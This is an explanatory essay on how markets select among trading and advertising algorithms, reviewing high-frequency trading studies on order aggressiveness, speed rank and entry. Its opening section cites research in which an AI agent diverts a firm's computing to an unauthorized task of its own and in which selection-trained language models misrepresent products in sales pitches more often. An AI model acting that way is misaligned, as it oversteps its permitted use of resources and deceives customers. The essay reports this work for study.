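# Selection among competing algorithms in high-frequency trading and advertising auctions

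## How a market selects among algorithms, and what "aggressive" means

Securities exchanges and online advertising auctions are markets in which computer programs deal directly with one another, thousands of times a second. People set the programs' goals and limits, and later decide which programs to keep. Selection is the change in the shares of competing algorithms that occurs because some earn more, grow faster or survive longer than others. Exchanges and ad platforms log their transactions in great detail, so their records provide evidence on how fast an algorithm that limits how hard it pursues its goal loses share to a rival that does not.

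### Why AI researchers ask

Most theory about AI agents concerns maximizers. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, from SatisfIA, a research project on alternatives to maximizers, defines a maximizer as an agent that searches for the action with the highest expected score on some objective function and then takes it. This becomes a problem when the function leaves out something people care about. According to *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), safety researchers fear that an absolute focus on such a flawed reward will have harmful side effects, and this concern has led to interest in agents with no incentive to over-optimize.

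An agent with a bounded aim has an objective with a built-in stopping point. A satisficing agent accepts any option that meets a preset standard. A quantilizer picks at random from the top few percent of possible actions, ranked by expected return. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that lets the user state a range of acceptable results, such as ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mixture, at no more than one euro apiece. At each step, the agent works out which expected totals it can still reach after each possible action, and chooses so that the expected result stays inside the range. Many plans usually qualify, so the agent can prefer a cautious one.

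*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* points out that an agent told to reach *at least* some value can satisfy its instructions by maximizing, whereas an agent told to hit the value exactly cannot. A trading program told to earn at least $10,000 a day may therefore behave just like one told to earn as much as possible.

The common objection is that designs like these would not last in a competitive economy. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern, argues that systems that only advise people will be less efficient and less valuable than systems that act for themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that commercial AI will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, differences in survival and reproduction, and inheritance), because there will be many designs, some will do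 better, and firms will copy those. Restraint then loses because an agent told "never break the law" has fewer moves open to it than one told "don't get caught", and the less scrupulous agent does better whenever an extra move helps, even if that is rare.

For an agent acting alone this is hard to dispute, since taking options away cannot raise the best score it can reach, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized Hendrycks for offering verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics have many usable models. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) provides an economic model of a related problem, in which an AI agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful services and an unauthorized task of its own. Diverting capacity cuts output, which raises the marginal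 profit from useful work. If the agent also cares about the firm's business (because revenue pays for its computing, say), that higher profit gives it an incentive to divert less. Prices can therefore restrain a misbehaving agent in the model, although the prospect of a loss common to all firms weakens the restraint.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich dispute even the direction of the effect. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and an airline with a bad record can go under. What spreads depends on what buyers reward and who controls the copying. They do accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that reproduce without human supervision. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control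 reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without people directing it. They are more worried than Boudry and Friederich that AI will move from the first kind of scenario to the second.

Drexler, in *The Resource Frame* (2026), adds that AI development selects parameters and designs for their usefulness to people, and that the training objective does not include a system's own survival. But he cautions that selection for pleasing people can produce systems that please them in harmful ways, and there is some experimental evidence for that. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small language models write sales pitches for simulated customers, kept the pitches that most customers preferred, and trained the models on them. One version of the Llama model then won about 56% of head-to-head comparisons against its untrained self, while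 the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Human judges also preferred its pitches in 520 of 925 cases. The result for the Qwen model is weaker evidence, because in one training run misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% but the win rate hardly changed. El and Zou also did the selecting themselves, and they did not measure how quickly an honest seller would lose customers to a dishonest one.

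Selection in trading and advertising resembles both breeding and natural selection in an ecosystem. Firms decide which algorithms to keep, retire and copy, as a breeder would, but they judge them mostly by the money they make. On most stock exchanges, traders also cannot see who is on the other side of a trade, so customers cannot reward a restrained algorithm the way passengers reward a careful airline. If bounded aims are a serious disadvantage anywhere, they should be one in these markets.

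### Trading on an order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each security, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. An offer waiting in the book at a stated price is called a resting order. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $99.99 and the lowest offer to sell is $100.01. The two-cent gap is the spread. Traders provide liquidity when they post resting orders and take it when they trade immediately against them. A market maker posts orders to both buy and sell. If it buys at $99.99 and sells at $100.01 while the price stays the same, it keeps the two cents.

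Most exchanges match orders by price-time priority. The best price trades first, and among orders at the same price the earliest trades first. This gives even patient traders a reason to be fast, because an order at the back of a long queue may never trade, or may trade only after a better-informed trader has filled every order ahead of it.

That last danger is adverse selection, the tendency of a resting order to trade just when the trade is bad for its owner. The market maker selling at $100.01 when the share is worth $100.00 earns one cent a share from an ordinary buyer. But if news raises the share's value to $100.10 and a quick trader buys at $100.01 before the market maker can cancel its order, the market maker loses nine cents a share. That loss wipes out the profit from nine ordinary trades of the same size, so a market maker that suffers it once in every ten trades earns nothing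 and must widen its spread, get faster or leave.

Sniping, or latency arbitrage, is what traders call trading against an out-of-date quote after public news, before its owner can cancel it. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021) describes firms placing their computers in the exchange's data center to save millionths of a second in such races. Latency is reaction time, but winning depends on relative latency, a firm's rank among its competitors. If every firm halves its reaction time, the same firms win. The main contestants are high-frequency traders (HFTs), firms that trade their own money by computer at very high speed and volume and hold positions only briefly. Some snipe while others try to cancel, and many do both in the same day.

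### Auctions for advertising

Online advertisers bid for impressions. An impression is a single showing of one advertisement to one person. When somebody opens a web page with an empty ad slot, the publisher's software sends a description of the slot, and often of the visitor, to an ad exchange, which passes it to several buying platforms, companies that bid for advertisers. Each platform estimates what the impression is worth to its clients and returns a bid. If one visitor in a thousand will make a purchase that yields $5 of profit, the impression is worth half a cent. The industry quotes prices per thousand impressions, so this would be $5. The exchange picks a winner and the ad appears, usually before the page has finished loading.

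A bidder's best strategy depends on the payment rule. Suppose an advertiser values a thousand impressions at $5 and the highest rival bid is $3. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest losing bid, so the advertiser pays $3 whether it bids $4 or $5 and may as well bid its true value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so bidding $5 would leave no profit. The advertiser does better to estimate the highest rival bid and bid slightly above it. Bidding below one's value in this way is called bid shading. Most advertisers give an autobidder a goal, a budget and perhaps a target return, and the software sets the bids.

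Speed matters less in advertising auctions than on a stock exchange. A bid must arrive before the deadline, but arriving earlier than other bids gives it no priority. A buying platform gains an advantage mainly by better predicting which visitors will buy and what its rivals will bid.

### Three things called "aggressive"

People who write about these markets use "aggressive" for several kinds of behavior that have little to do with one another.

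In trading, "aggressive" usually describes taking resting orders. Order aggressiveness is the fraction of a trader's volume that comes from taking others' resting orders rather than having its own taken. A firm that trades a million shares in a day, including 700,000 by taking resting orders, has an order aggressiveness of 0.7. In advertising, "aggressive" more often means bidding high. The AI argument concerns goal aggressiveness, which is how far an algorithm goes in pursuing its objective, from stopping at a target or cap to maximizing without limit.

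How aggressively an algorithm trades or bids does not show whether its goal is bounded. A market maker can have an order aggressiveness close to zero, with its orders resting in the queue all day, and still maximize profit without any limit, because waiting is how it makes the most money. A pension fund's selling program may take every available resting order and stop for good once it has sold 50,000 shares. Similarly, an advertiser whose aim is bounded by a $500 daily budget may bid its full value of $8 and use up the budget by lunchtime, while an unlimited profit maximizer with the same value shades its bid to $5.

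So we could not conclude anything about bounded aims just from evidence that patient traders lost share to order-takers. We would also need to know the programs' objectives, which trading firms rarely publish.

Bounds also differ in how much they restrain an algorithm, and a bound has no effect until the algorithm reaches it. An autobidder set to get as many clicks as possible for $500 will stop spending at $500, but until then it maximizes like any other. A limit of 1,000 shares on a trader's position costs nothing if the trader would never hold more than 500, but it may cost most of the profit if the profitable moments call for 5,000.

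### The arithmetic of losing share

Suppose two algorithms each trade in proportion to their capital, and the rival's capital grows faster by g per period. Let s be the slower algorithm's share of the total. The ratio s/(1−s), its odds, is then just its capital divided by the rival's, and this ratio shrinks steadily:

s(t)/(1−s(t)) = s(0)/(1−s(0)) × e^(−gt)

If two algorithms start with equal shares and one grows 1% a month faster, the slower one has about 47% after a year. If the gap is 10% a month, it has about 23%.

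| Gap in growth per month | Share after 1 year | Share after 5 years | Time to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 35% | about 18 years |
| 3% | 41% | 14% | about 6 years |
| 10% | 23% | 0.2% | under 2 years |

The formula can also be used to calculate the difference in growth rates from a change in share. If an algorithm's share falls from 50% to 40% in a year, it has been growing about 3.4% a month more slowly than its rival.

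g is a difference in growth rates, not in profits. A large difference in earnings can produce a small difference in growth, because a firm does not grow from profits it pays out to its owners, and a market maker with twice the capital will not find twice as many spreads to earn. Selection can also run much faster than the formula implies. The second-fastest trader in a race may get nothing, even if it loses narrowly, and a firm can switch off a losing algorithm or copy a winning one overnight, so an algorithm's share can collapse without any firm failing. g also need not favor the maximizer, because the theory of growth-optimal betting shows that staking too much on each trade slows the long-run growth of capital.

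Researchers seldom observe a firm's capital, so they use proxies. Volume share is the easiest to get, but a firm may trade a great deal and earn very little. Revenue is closer to what drives growth, though it usually leaves out what the firm spent on computers, data and staff. The exit rate, the fraction of firms that stop trading within a given period, includes mergers and changes of plan as well as failures. The Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares, measures concentration. It equals 1 when one firm has the whole market and 0.5 when two firms split it evenly. For the pair of algorithms above, it rises from 0.50 to only 0.502 after a year at a 1% monthly gap, and to 0.64 at 10%. The index also doesn't depend on which firm holds which share, so it stays the same if a firm with 70% of the market and a firm with 30% trade places, even though selection has been drastic.

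## S&P 500 futures, 2010–2012: traders who take orders and traders who wait

Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014), in *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading*, compared HFTs that mostly take resting orders with HFTs that mostly post them. They used records from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, covering the E-mini S&P 500 futures contract from August 2010 to August 2012. The records include an identifier for the buyer and seller in every trade, which few researchers get.

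An E-mini contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index, which came to roughly $50,000 at the time. In August 2010 traders exchanged about 3.2 million contracts a day. The contract suits the question because trading in it is zero-sum before fees. One account's gain is another's loss, and the records show which accounts gained and which lost. The contract also trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, so an account's share of volume there is its share of the whole market. In stocks, a trader that disappears from one exchange may have moved to another. The Chicago exchange also had no official market makers for the contract and paid no rebates for posting orders, so traders who posted orders and waited did so because it was profitable.

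### Sorting the accounts

Baron and colleagues counted an account as a high-frequency trader if it traded more than 5,000 contracts on its median day, ended the day holding less than 5% of that day's volume, and kept the range of its position during the day below 10% of volume. Eighty-five accounts qualified. They treated each account as a separate firm, although some firms ran several accounts.

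They then sorted the accounts by the share of their volume that came from taking resting orders. The share was more than 60% for the 18 Aggressive accounts, less than 20% for the 28 Passive accounts, and in between for the 39 Mixed accounts. In August 2010, it was 84% for the Aggressive accounts and 12% for the Passive accounts.

These labels describe how aggressive an account's orders were, not whether its aim was bounded. HFT accounts generally kept their positions within sharp limits, sometimes exactly 100 or 200 contracts, and the entry test excluded any account that let its position grow large. So we can't learn from the study how an account without a risk limit would have done.

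### Who earned more

A day's profit is the cash an account received from selling, minus the cash it paid for buying, plus the closing value of any position left over. To get a return, Baron and colleagues divided this by the full value of the largest position the account held that month. An account whose largest position was 200 contracts counts as having $10 million of capital, so a $20,000 profit is a 0.2% return for the day. The exchange required a deposit of only about a tenth of a contract's value, so true returns on capital were probably several times higher.

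The study reports two measures built on these returns. Alpha is the part of a return that exposure to well-known sources of profit doesn't explain. The four-factor version comes from a regression:

return = α + b₁(market) + b₂(size) + b₃(value) + b₄(momentum) + error

The last three factors are the profits from holding small companies rather than large ones, cheap shares rather than expensive ones, and recent winners rather than recent losers. HFTs hold positions so briefly that the correction hardly matters. The average return across all 85 accounts was 39.49% a year, and the average alpha was 39.78%.

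The Sharpe ratio measures how steady a return is. It is the average daily return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of daily returns and multiplied by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. The risk-free rate was about zero in these years, so an account that averages 0.1% a day with a standard deviation of 0.3% has a Sharpe ratio of about 5.3. Baron and colleagues put the ratio for the S&P 500 itself at 0.31.

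| | Aggressive | Mixed | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly alpha, mean | 90.67% | 28.18% | 23.22% |
| Yearly alpha, median | 37.06% | 23.15% | 14.88% |
| Sharpe ratio, mean | 4.29 | 5.26 | 5.85 |
| Sharpe ratio, median | 3.86 | 4.38 | 4.52 |
| Average gross revenue per account per day | $74,000 | $27,910 | $12,600 |

Aggressive accounts earned more than Passive accounts, but less steadily. The Aggressive mean of 90.67% is a poor guide to what a typical account earned, because a few very large winners pull it far above the median. The standard deviation across the 18 Aggressive accounts is 175 percentage points. If we treat the accounts as independent draws, the 67-point gap between the Aggressive and Passive means has a standard error of about 41 points, so it is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Neither is the gap in mean Sharpe ratios, which is 1.56 with a standard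 error of about 1.3. Medians are a safer comparison, and the median Aggressive account earned about two and a half times as much as the median Passive one.

*Exploratory Trading* (Clark-Joseph, 2012) provides an outside check, also using account-level records from the E-mini market. Of the 30 HFTs Clark-Joseph identified, only eight made money overall on the orders they took. Taking orders was evidently very profitable for some accounts, but most HFTs did not profit from it.

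For selection, the Aggressive accounts' higher return should matter more than their lower Sharpe ratio. Volatility slows the compounding of capital by roughly half the variance of returns. Yearly standard deviations were about 28% for Aggressive accounts and 9% for Passive ones, so volatility reduced yearly growth by about four percentage points for the former and less than half a point for the latter, which is small next to the difference in returns. The risk of ruin was also low. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, November 2012), a draft from the same project, modeled an account with $10 million of capital, an average daily profit of $45,000 and a standard deviation of $170,000. Its chance of ever losing everything was below one in 10,000. Accounts that left this market had probably stopped earning enough to be worth running, rather than run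 out of money.

### Where the takers' profits came from

Baron and colleagues measured how much each group of traders gained or lost to each other group in August 2010, valuing every trade at the price one minute later. On this measure, Aggressive accounts made $21.95 million. About $7.19 million came from Mixed accounts and $2.56 million from Passive ones, so 44% of the total came from other HFTs. Most of the rest, $8.17 million, came from a catch-all group of hedge funds, arbitrageurs and other medium-sized traders.

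Passive accounts earned about $4.46 million from everyone outside high-frequency trading, then lost $3.96 million of it to adverse selection by Aggressive and Mixed accounts. They kept roughly $500,000, or 11 cents of every dollar.

Baron and colleagues also broke each account's profits down by time horizon, by checking whether its position tended to rise before the price did over short cycles or long ones. The median Aggressive account lost money on most horizons shorter than 1,000 market transactions (about 100 seconds) and made its money on horizons from there up to 100,000 transactions (nearly three hours). Passive accounts had the reverse pattern. A trader who snipes an old quote should profit almost at once, so many of the Aggressive accounts were probably forecasting prices over minutes or hours and paying the spread to act on the forecast.

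In the first analysis, Aggressive accounts as a group made large profits after one minute, but in the second, the median account was losing money at about that horizon. A few very profitable accounts could explain the difference. The 44% is a share of short-term profit, but the November 2012 draft puts the Aggressive group's profit for the month at only about $11 million when valued at each day's closing price.

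### What happened to their shares

Aggressive accounts gained share, as expected if higher returns translated directly into growth. On the same assumption, Mixed accounts should have come second and Passive accounts should have lost the most, but neither happened.

Aggressive accounts went from 15.22% of market volume in August 2010 to 22.63% in August 2012, while Mixed accounts fell from 30.28% to 24.59%. Baron and colleagues don't state the final Passive share, but it follows from the total for all HFTs, which was 55.53%:

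55.53 − 22.63 − 24.59 = 8.31

Passive accounts had started at 8.87%, so they lost about half a percentage point in two years.

These changes imply, by the odds formula from the previous section, that Aggressive volume grew about 1.9% a month faster than Passive volume and 2.5% a month faster than Mixed volume. At 1.9% a month, two groups starting with equal shares would take between nine and ten years to reach a 90–10 split. Passive volume grew about 0.6% a month faster than Mixed volume, even though the typical Mixed account had the higher return.

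The Aggressive gain is too large to be daily noise, since the group's best single day in August 2010 was 17.57%. It also didn't come from accounts changing their style, because no account that started as Mixed or Passive became Aggressive in the two years, according to the November 2012 draft by Baron and colleagues. Either existing Aggressive accounts must have traded more relative to the others, or new ones must have arrived. A firm that wanted to copy a successful taker could have opened a new account, which the records would count as an entrant.

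The levels are less reliable than the changes because they depend on how accounts are classified. The August 2012 draft of *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* used a 40% cutoff for Aggressive accounts and a different test for identifying HFTs. Under those rules, the Aggressive share of volume in August 2010 was 25%.

The Passive share didn't collapse, partly because nobody can take an order unless somebody has posted it. Counting both sides of each trade, exactly half of all volume always comes from traders who waited. Takers can drive out particular market makers, but that half remains. Mixed accounts also did much of the waiting. They took for only 37% of their volume and were much larger as a group, so in August 2010 they owned about 38% of the resting orders that traded, against about 16% for Passive accounts. When Mixed accounts shrank, the market lost some of its largest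 providers of liquidity, and the remaining accounts had fewer rivals in the queue.

Selection did take place among the Passive accounts themselves. Baron and colleagues calculated Herfindahl indexes for each group:

| | Late 2010 | July–August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, profit | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Mixed, profit | 0.287 | 0.412 |
| Passive, profit | 0.287 | 0.545 |
| Aggressive, volume | 0.200 | 0.199 |
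| Mixed, volume | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Passive, volume | 0.129 | 0.331 |

A volume index of 0.129 corresponds to about eight equal accounts, and 0.331 to about three. Most of this change had happened by the first half of 2011. The profit index of 0.545 understates how many accounts made money over time, because Baron and colleagues calculated it day by day and left out every account that lost money that day. The monthly Passive profit index in the November 2012 draft rose from 0.116 in August 2010 to 0.261 in August 2012, which is still a large increase. A handful of market makers took over business that many had shared, but the group's total share does not show this shift.

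Profits also varied widely from month to month. In August 2011 the Aggressive accounts together made $2.75 million a day. In January 2012 they lost about $86,000 a day, while the Passive accounts made about $403,000. Aggressive profits rose with market volatility, but the other two groups' profits did not. The shares might have changed differently over two years with a different mix of calm and volatile months.

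### Newcomers and leavers

Entry was hardest for Aggressive traders, the group that was gaining share. An established Aggressive account earned 0.665% a day, while one in its first month earned 0.749 percentage points less, losing about 0.08% a day. (The study's description suggests that its indicators for the second and third months also cover the first, in which case the loss was larger.) New Mixed accounts earned less than established ones but still made money. New Passive accounts' first-month earnings did not differ significantly from those of established ones.

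New Aggressive accounts also quit more often. In their first month their probability of leaving on any given day was 1.86 percentage points higher than for more established Aggressive accounts. Suppose this extra risk is the same every day, is independent from one day to the next, and applies over 21 trading days. The chance that it ends an account within the month is then

1 − (1 − 0.0186)²¹ ≈ 33%

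This is in addition to whatever risk established accounts faced. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 54% a month. For new Passive accounts, the extra daily risk was 0.17 percentage points, or 3.5% a month, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the confidence interval for that estimate reaches 22% a month, so Passive newcomers may have faced a real disadvantage that the sample was too small to detect.

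The higher exit rate of new accounts is a more robust finding than their first-month loss. In the November 2012 draft, Baron and colleagues used the logarithm of profit and controlled for volume, volatility and order aggressiveness. With these changes, new Aggressive accounts did significantly worse over their first three or four months, but not over their first month alone. They still left more often, as did new Mixed accounts. Baron and colleagues also caution that the established accounts had already survived, so their better results need not mean that experience helps.

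Poor performers did not last long in any group. Baron and colleagues ranked the accounts in each group by profit in August 2010. All the Aggressive and Mixed accounts in the bottom third of their groups had left by January 2012, and all the Passive ones by April 2012. Among the accounts that stayed, the August 2010 leaders remained ahead in the Aggressive and Mixed groups but not in the Passive group, where an early lead seems to have been mostly luck.

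### Speed, costs and what the study could not measure

Speed was part of the winners' advantage. Baron and colleagues estimated reaction time from how quickly an account could switch from having its order taken to taking somebody else's. In all three groups, accounts that ranked faster made more, and the relationship was steepest for Aggressive accounts. In the November 2012 draft, with controls and absolute speed added, speed rank still clearly mattered for Aggressive accounts but no longer did for the other two groups. The measure works poorly for accounts that almost never switch, such as the purest takers and the purest market makers.

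All the profit figures here are before costs. Baron and colleagues left out spending on computers, staff and risk systems because they could not estimate it. The exchange's fee of $0.15 per contract alone would take 37% of the median Passive account's revenue per contract ($0.41) and 23% of the median Aggressive account's ($0.65). The larger costs could instead fall more heavily on Aggressive accounts. If those traders have to spend more to stay fastest, their net advantage is smaller than the medians suggest.

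The records also cover only one contract. A Passive account that looked unprofitable in the E-mini may have belonged to a firm hedging trades made elsewhere, and an account that left may have moved to another market. These results remain in a working paper, and its published successor, *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2019), uses Swedish data instead and focuses on relative latency.

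## Swedish shares, 2010–2014: relative speed and the fate of entrants

In the E-mini records, accounts that ranked faster earned more in all three groups. Baron and colleagues' Swedish study focuses mainly on speed, following 16 high-frequency trading firms in 25 large shares from January 2010 to December 2014. The detailed figures come from the study's 2017 working-paper version.

The records come from Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial regulator, and identify the firms behind each trade on every venue, so a firm that shifts its business from Stockholm to a rival exchange in London stays in the data. Baron and colleagues included any firm that described itself as a high-frequency trader and traded at least 10 million kronor (somewhat more than $1 million) on at least 50 days. They calculated revenue as in the futures study. The median firm made 6,990 kronor a day, or about $900. A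 firm at the 90th percentile made 61,354 kronor a day. About a quarter of the firms lost money on average.

### Measuring reaction time

Baron and colleagues looked for cases where somebody took a firm's resting order and the firm then took another trader's order in the same share, on the same exchange, within one second. They recorded the time between the two trades. For each firm, they kept the 0.1% quantile of these times in each month, which is roughly the tenth-shortest for a firm with 10,000 of them. An average would include many occasions when the firm had no reason to hurry.

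On this measure, the fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds (millionths of a second) in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. The average for the five fastest firms fell from more than 1,280 microseconds to nearly the fastest firm's time over the same period. The average for all firms stayed close to 25,000 microseconds because the slower ones did not get faster.

### What a firm's rank was worth

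To separate rank from absolute speed, Baron and colleagues put both into one regression, with one observation per firm per month:

revenue = a + b₁ log(latency) + b₂(fastest firm) + b₃(top five) + controls + month effects + error

When absolute latency is the only explanatory variable besides the month effects, a firm that is one standard deviation slower earns 14,020 kronor less a day. Adding the two rank variables reduces that difference to 1,063 kronor, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

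With the controls added as well, a firm outside the top five earns 10,894 kronor a day. Belonging to the top five adds 15,451 kronor, and being the fastest adds another 24,639. The fastest firm therefore earns about 51,000 kronor a day, nearly five times as much as a slow one. A second version of the regression gives each of the five places its own estimate, with slower firms earning 9,568 kronor:

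| Speed rank | Extra revenue per day (kronor) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44,007 | 11,886 |
| 2 | 29,165 | 10,847 |
| 3 | 24,967 | 14,052 |
| 4 | 16,243 | 7,722 |
| 5 | 5,422 | 7,618 |

A contest over rank should produce this order, but with only 16 firms the sizes of the differences are very uncertain. In the main regression, the 95% confidence interval for the fastest firm's extra 24,639 kronor runs from about 600 to 48,600. The fivefold gap is also estimated with absolute latency held constant, although the fastest firm has lower absolute latency too. The coefficient on absolute latency is positive in this version, so including its effect would narrow the gap, but the coefficient is smaller than its standard error.

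Baron and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other measures of speed. The first is how often a firm is first to post an order after a trade has emptied a price level. By that measure the fastest firm's advantage is larger, at 51,684 kronor. The second is the average of all gaps shorter than a millisecond. With that measure, neither rank variable has a significant effect on revenue once the controls are included. A firm's top speed seems to matter more than its typical speed.

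The controls include order aggressiveness, which was the main difference between firms in the futures study. A firm whose order aggressiveness is one standard deviation higher earns 5,481 kronor more a day, with a standard error of 3,865, so the effect could easily be zero; it is statistically significant only with the average-gap measure. Adding all the controls together cuts the top-five advantage by about a third and the fastest firm's additional advantage by about a sixth, so order aggressiveness does not fully explain the advantage of speed.

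Baron and colleagues also controlled for each firm's largest position during the day divided by its trading volume, which bears more directly on bounded aims. Firms one standard deviation higher on this ratio earned 21,008 kronor less. Firms that kept their positions small relative to volume therefore tended to earn more revenue, as we would expect if a tight risk limit barely reduces a fast trader's revenue. This doesn't prove that the limits helped, since a firm that trades often for any reason will have a low ratio.

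These figures, like those for the E-mini, leave out costs, so Baron and colleagues checked the public filings of five trading firms. In 2014 the American firm KCG had nearly twice the trading revenue of its competitor Virtu, and it spent 22.7% of that revenue on technology and other fixed costs, against 17.7% at Virtu. The researchers found no sign in the filings that costs cancel out the advantage of high-revenue firms. But the filings cover each firm's worldwide business, so they can't show what the fastest firm in Stockholm spent to be fastest.

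### How speed earned money

The fastest firms traded far more than the others but did not clearly earn more per krona traded. A firm outside the top five traded about 198 million kronor a day, and the fastest traded about 680 million. Dividing estimated revenues by these volumes gives about 55 kronor per million traded for the slower firm and 75 for the fastest, a small difference compared with the fivefold gap in revenue.

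Suppose two firms notice the same out-of-date quote, and whichever takes it first makes 100 kronor while the other makes nothing. The slower firm then has fewer trades on its record, but those it has are just as profitable. Trade records can only suggest this explanation, because they don't include attempts that arrived too late.

Speed helped firms both when they took resting orders and when their own resting orders were filled. For orders they took, Baron and colleagues measured price impact, which is how far the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moved in the taker's favor from just before a trade to ten seconds after it. Slower firms' trades had an average impact of 3.96 basis points (hundredths of a percent), and the five fastest firms' average was 0.645 basis points, or 16%, higher. For resting orders, they measured the realized spread, the difference between the trade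 price and the midpoint ten seconds later, which is what the firm keeps after adverse selection. It was about zero for slower firms and 0.477 basis points higher for the five fastest.

Baron and colleagues conclude that relative latency, rather than absolute latency, is responsible in both cases. Their estimates for waiting do not quite support this, because absolute latency has a strongly significant effect on the realized spread even controlling for rank. A market maker that halves its reaction time can escape some slower takers even if its rank among the 16 firms stays the same.

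They also found that, in the second after a large move in Swedish share-index futures, the five fastest firms were 0.8 percentage points more likely than the others to take orders in the direction of the move, and 1.5 points less likely to have a resting order taken by somebody trading in that direction. These differences are small, but they show the same firms using speed both to take others' orders and to avoid having their own taken.

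### Two upgrades in Stockholm

Fast firms might earn more because they are better at everything, including speed. To test this, Baron and colleagues used two dates, March 14, 2011 and September 17, 2012, when the Stockholm exchange began selling faster connections to firms that kept their computers in its data center. Around these dates, three firms rose in the speed ranking (two in 2011 and one in 2012) and four fell.

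| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that rose in rank | 9,537 | 52,770 | +43,233 |
| Firms that fell in rank | 31,557 | 32,811 | +1,255 |

The risers' average daily revenue grew by about 42,000 kronor more than the fallers', and their trading volume grew by 172 million kronor more. Their revenue per krona traded did not improve significantly more than the fallers'.

Baron and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and it is weaker than their significance tests imply. They report a standard error of 6,533 kronor for the difference between the groups but 14,841 for the risers' change alone. If the firms are independent, the difference should have a standard error of about 15,000. The effect, which is based on seven firms, would then be a little under three standard errors from zero. The upgrades were also optional, and a firm that paid for a faster line may have improved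 its trading programs at the same time.

Only about half the exchange members who could buy the 2012 upgrade did so immediately. *Trading Fast and Slow*, a 2015 study of that upgrade by Brogaard, Hagströmer, Nordén and Riordan, found that the effective spread, roughly what a taker pays to trade at once, fell by 2.0% afterward. In Smith School of Business' *Paying for Speed*, Riordan says firms that supply liquidity are "almost forced to upgrade". If he is right, even a firm with no interest in sniping may have to spend heavily on speed to protect its resting orders.

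### Firms entering a new share

Baron and colleagues counted a firm as an entrant in a share for its first three months of trading it. Many entrants were therefore established firms expanding into another share, unlike the new accounts in the futures study.

An established firm earned about 1,430 kronor per day in each share. Entrants earned 1,900 kronor less than this in their first month and 3,050 less in their second, so they lost money in both. By the third month the difference was no longer significant. Entrants and established firms did not differ significantly in revenue per krona traded, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that they traded equally well.

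Entrants were also slower. Average latency was about 15 milliseconds for established firms, 59 for entrants in their first month and 149 for those in their second. The measure gives a firm the same latency in every share, so these differences arise because slow firms did more of the entering, not because a firm starts out slow in a new share and then learns.

Entrants were more likely to leave, though by much less than the study's text suggests. Baron and colleagues write that an entrant's daily probability of exit in the first month is 1.4%, which would remove about a quarter of entrants within 21 trading days. But their table gives estimates in thousandths, so its figure of 1.455 means that an entrant's daily probability of exit is 0.15 percentage points above the normal rate of 0.05%. The table must be right, because sixteen firms in 25 shares make at most 400 firm-share pairs, each of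 which can end only once, and a normal rate ten times higher would imply more than 1,200 exits.

At the lower rate, about 4% of entrants leave a share in their first month, compared with about 1% of established firms. New Aggressive accounts in the E-mini faced an extra risk of leaving of roughly 33% a month. Swedish entrants were at a disadvantage, but most lasted well beyond the months when they were losing money.

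### Concentration and the slower half

If being first is worth so much, a few firms should keep earning most of the revenue despite competition. Baron and colleagues found that the Herfindahl index of revenue stayed between 0.275 and 0.354 in every half-year, with no significant trend. A market split equally among three or four firms would be about as concentrated. The same firms also tended to stay ahead. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was typically 0.63 standard deviations above average in the next.

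The index of trading volume was less steady. It fell from 0.292 in early 2010 to 0.186 in late 2013, then rose to 0.290 by late 2014. A straight line fitted to these five years slopes slightly downward and does not show the fall or the recovery.

Competition reduced the margin on each trade. High-frequency firms together earned about 100 kronor per million traded in early 2010 and 44 in late 2014. But they traded three times as much, so their total revenue did not fall. These figures are more than a decade old, so we can't use them to judge how concentrated the business is today.

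Only about half the firms reacted at close to the fastest speeds, but the rest did not disappear. Many of them probably did not compete on speed. The median firm typically held a position for 55 seconds, and some held theirs for nearly four minutes. A firm forecasting prices over several minutes gains little from saving a few microseconds. Other slow firms may have accepted more risk or posted larger orders, which theorists have proposed as ways for slow traders to match the profits of fast ones.

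Canadian evidence supports the idea of separate niches. *Correlated High-Frequency Trading* (Boehmer, Li and Saar, 2015) found several strategies, each with multiple firms competing on it. In an early draft of the paper, 17 of the 31 high-frequency firms counted in the largest Canadian shares did not appear to follow any of the three main strategies.

Some of the slower Swedish firms, like some E-mini accounts, may also have been hedging profitable trades made elsewhere. All 16 firms traded internationally, and the data exclude futures and options.

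### When entry changed the market

In *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, Brogaard and Garriott (2019) followed Alpha, a new Canadian stock exchange, as 11 high-frequency firms began trading there over four years. They used the Toronto Stock Exchange as a control. As more of these firms arrived, Alpha's spreads converged on Toronto's, and trading became cheaper for everyone else.

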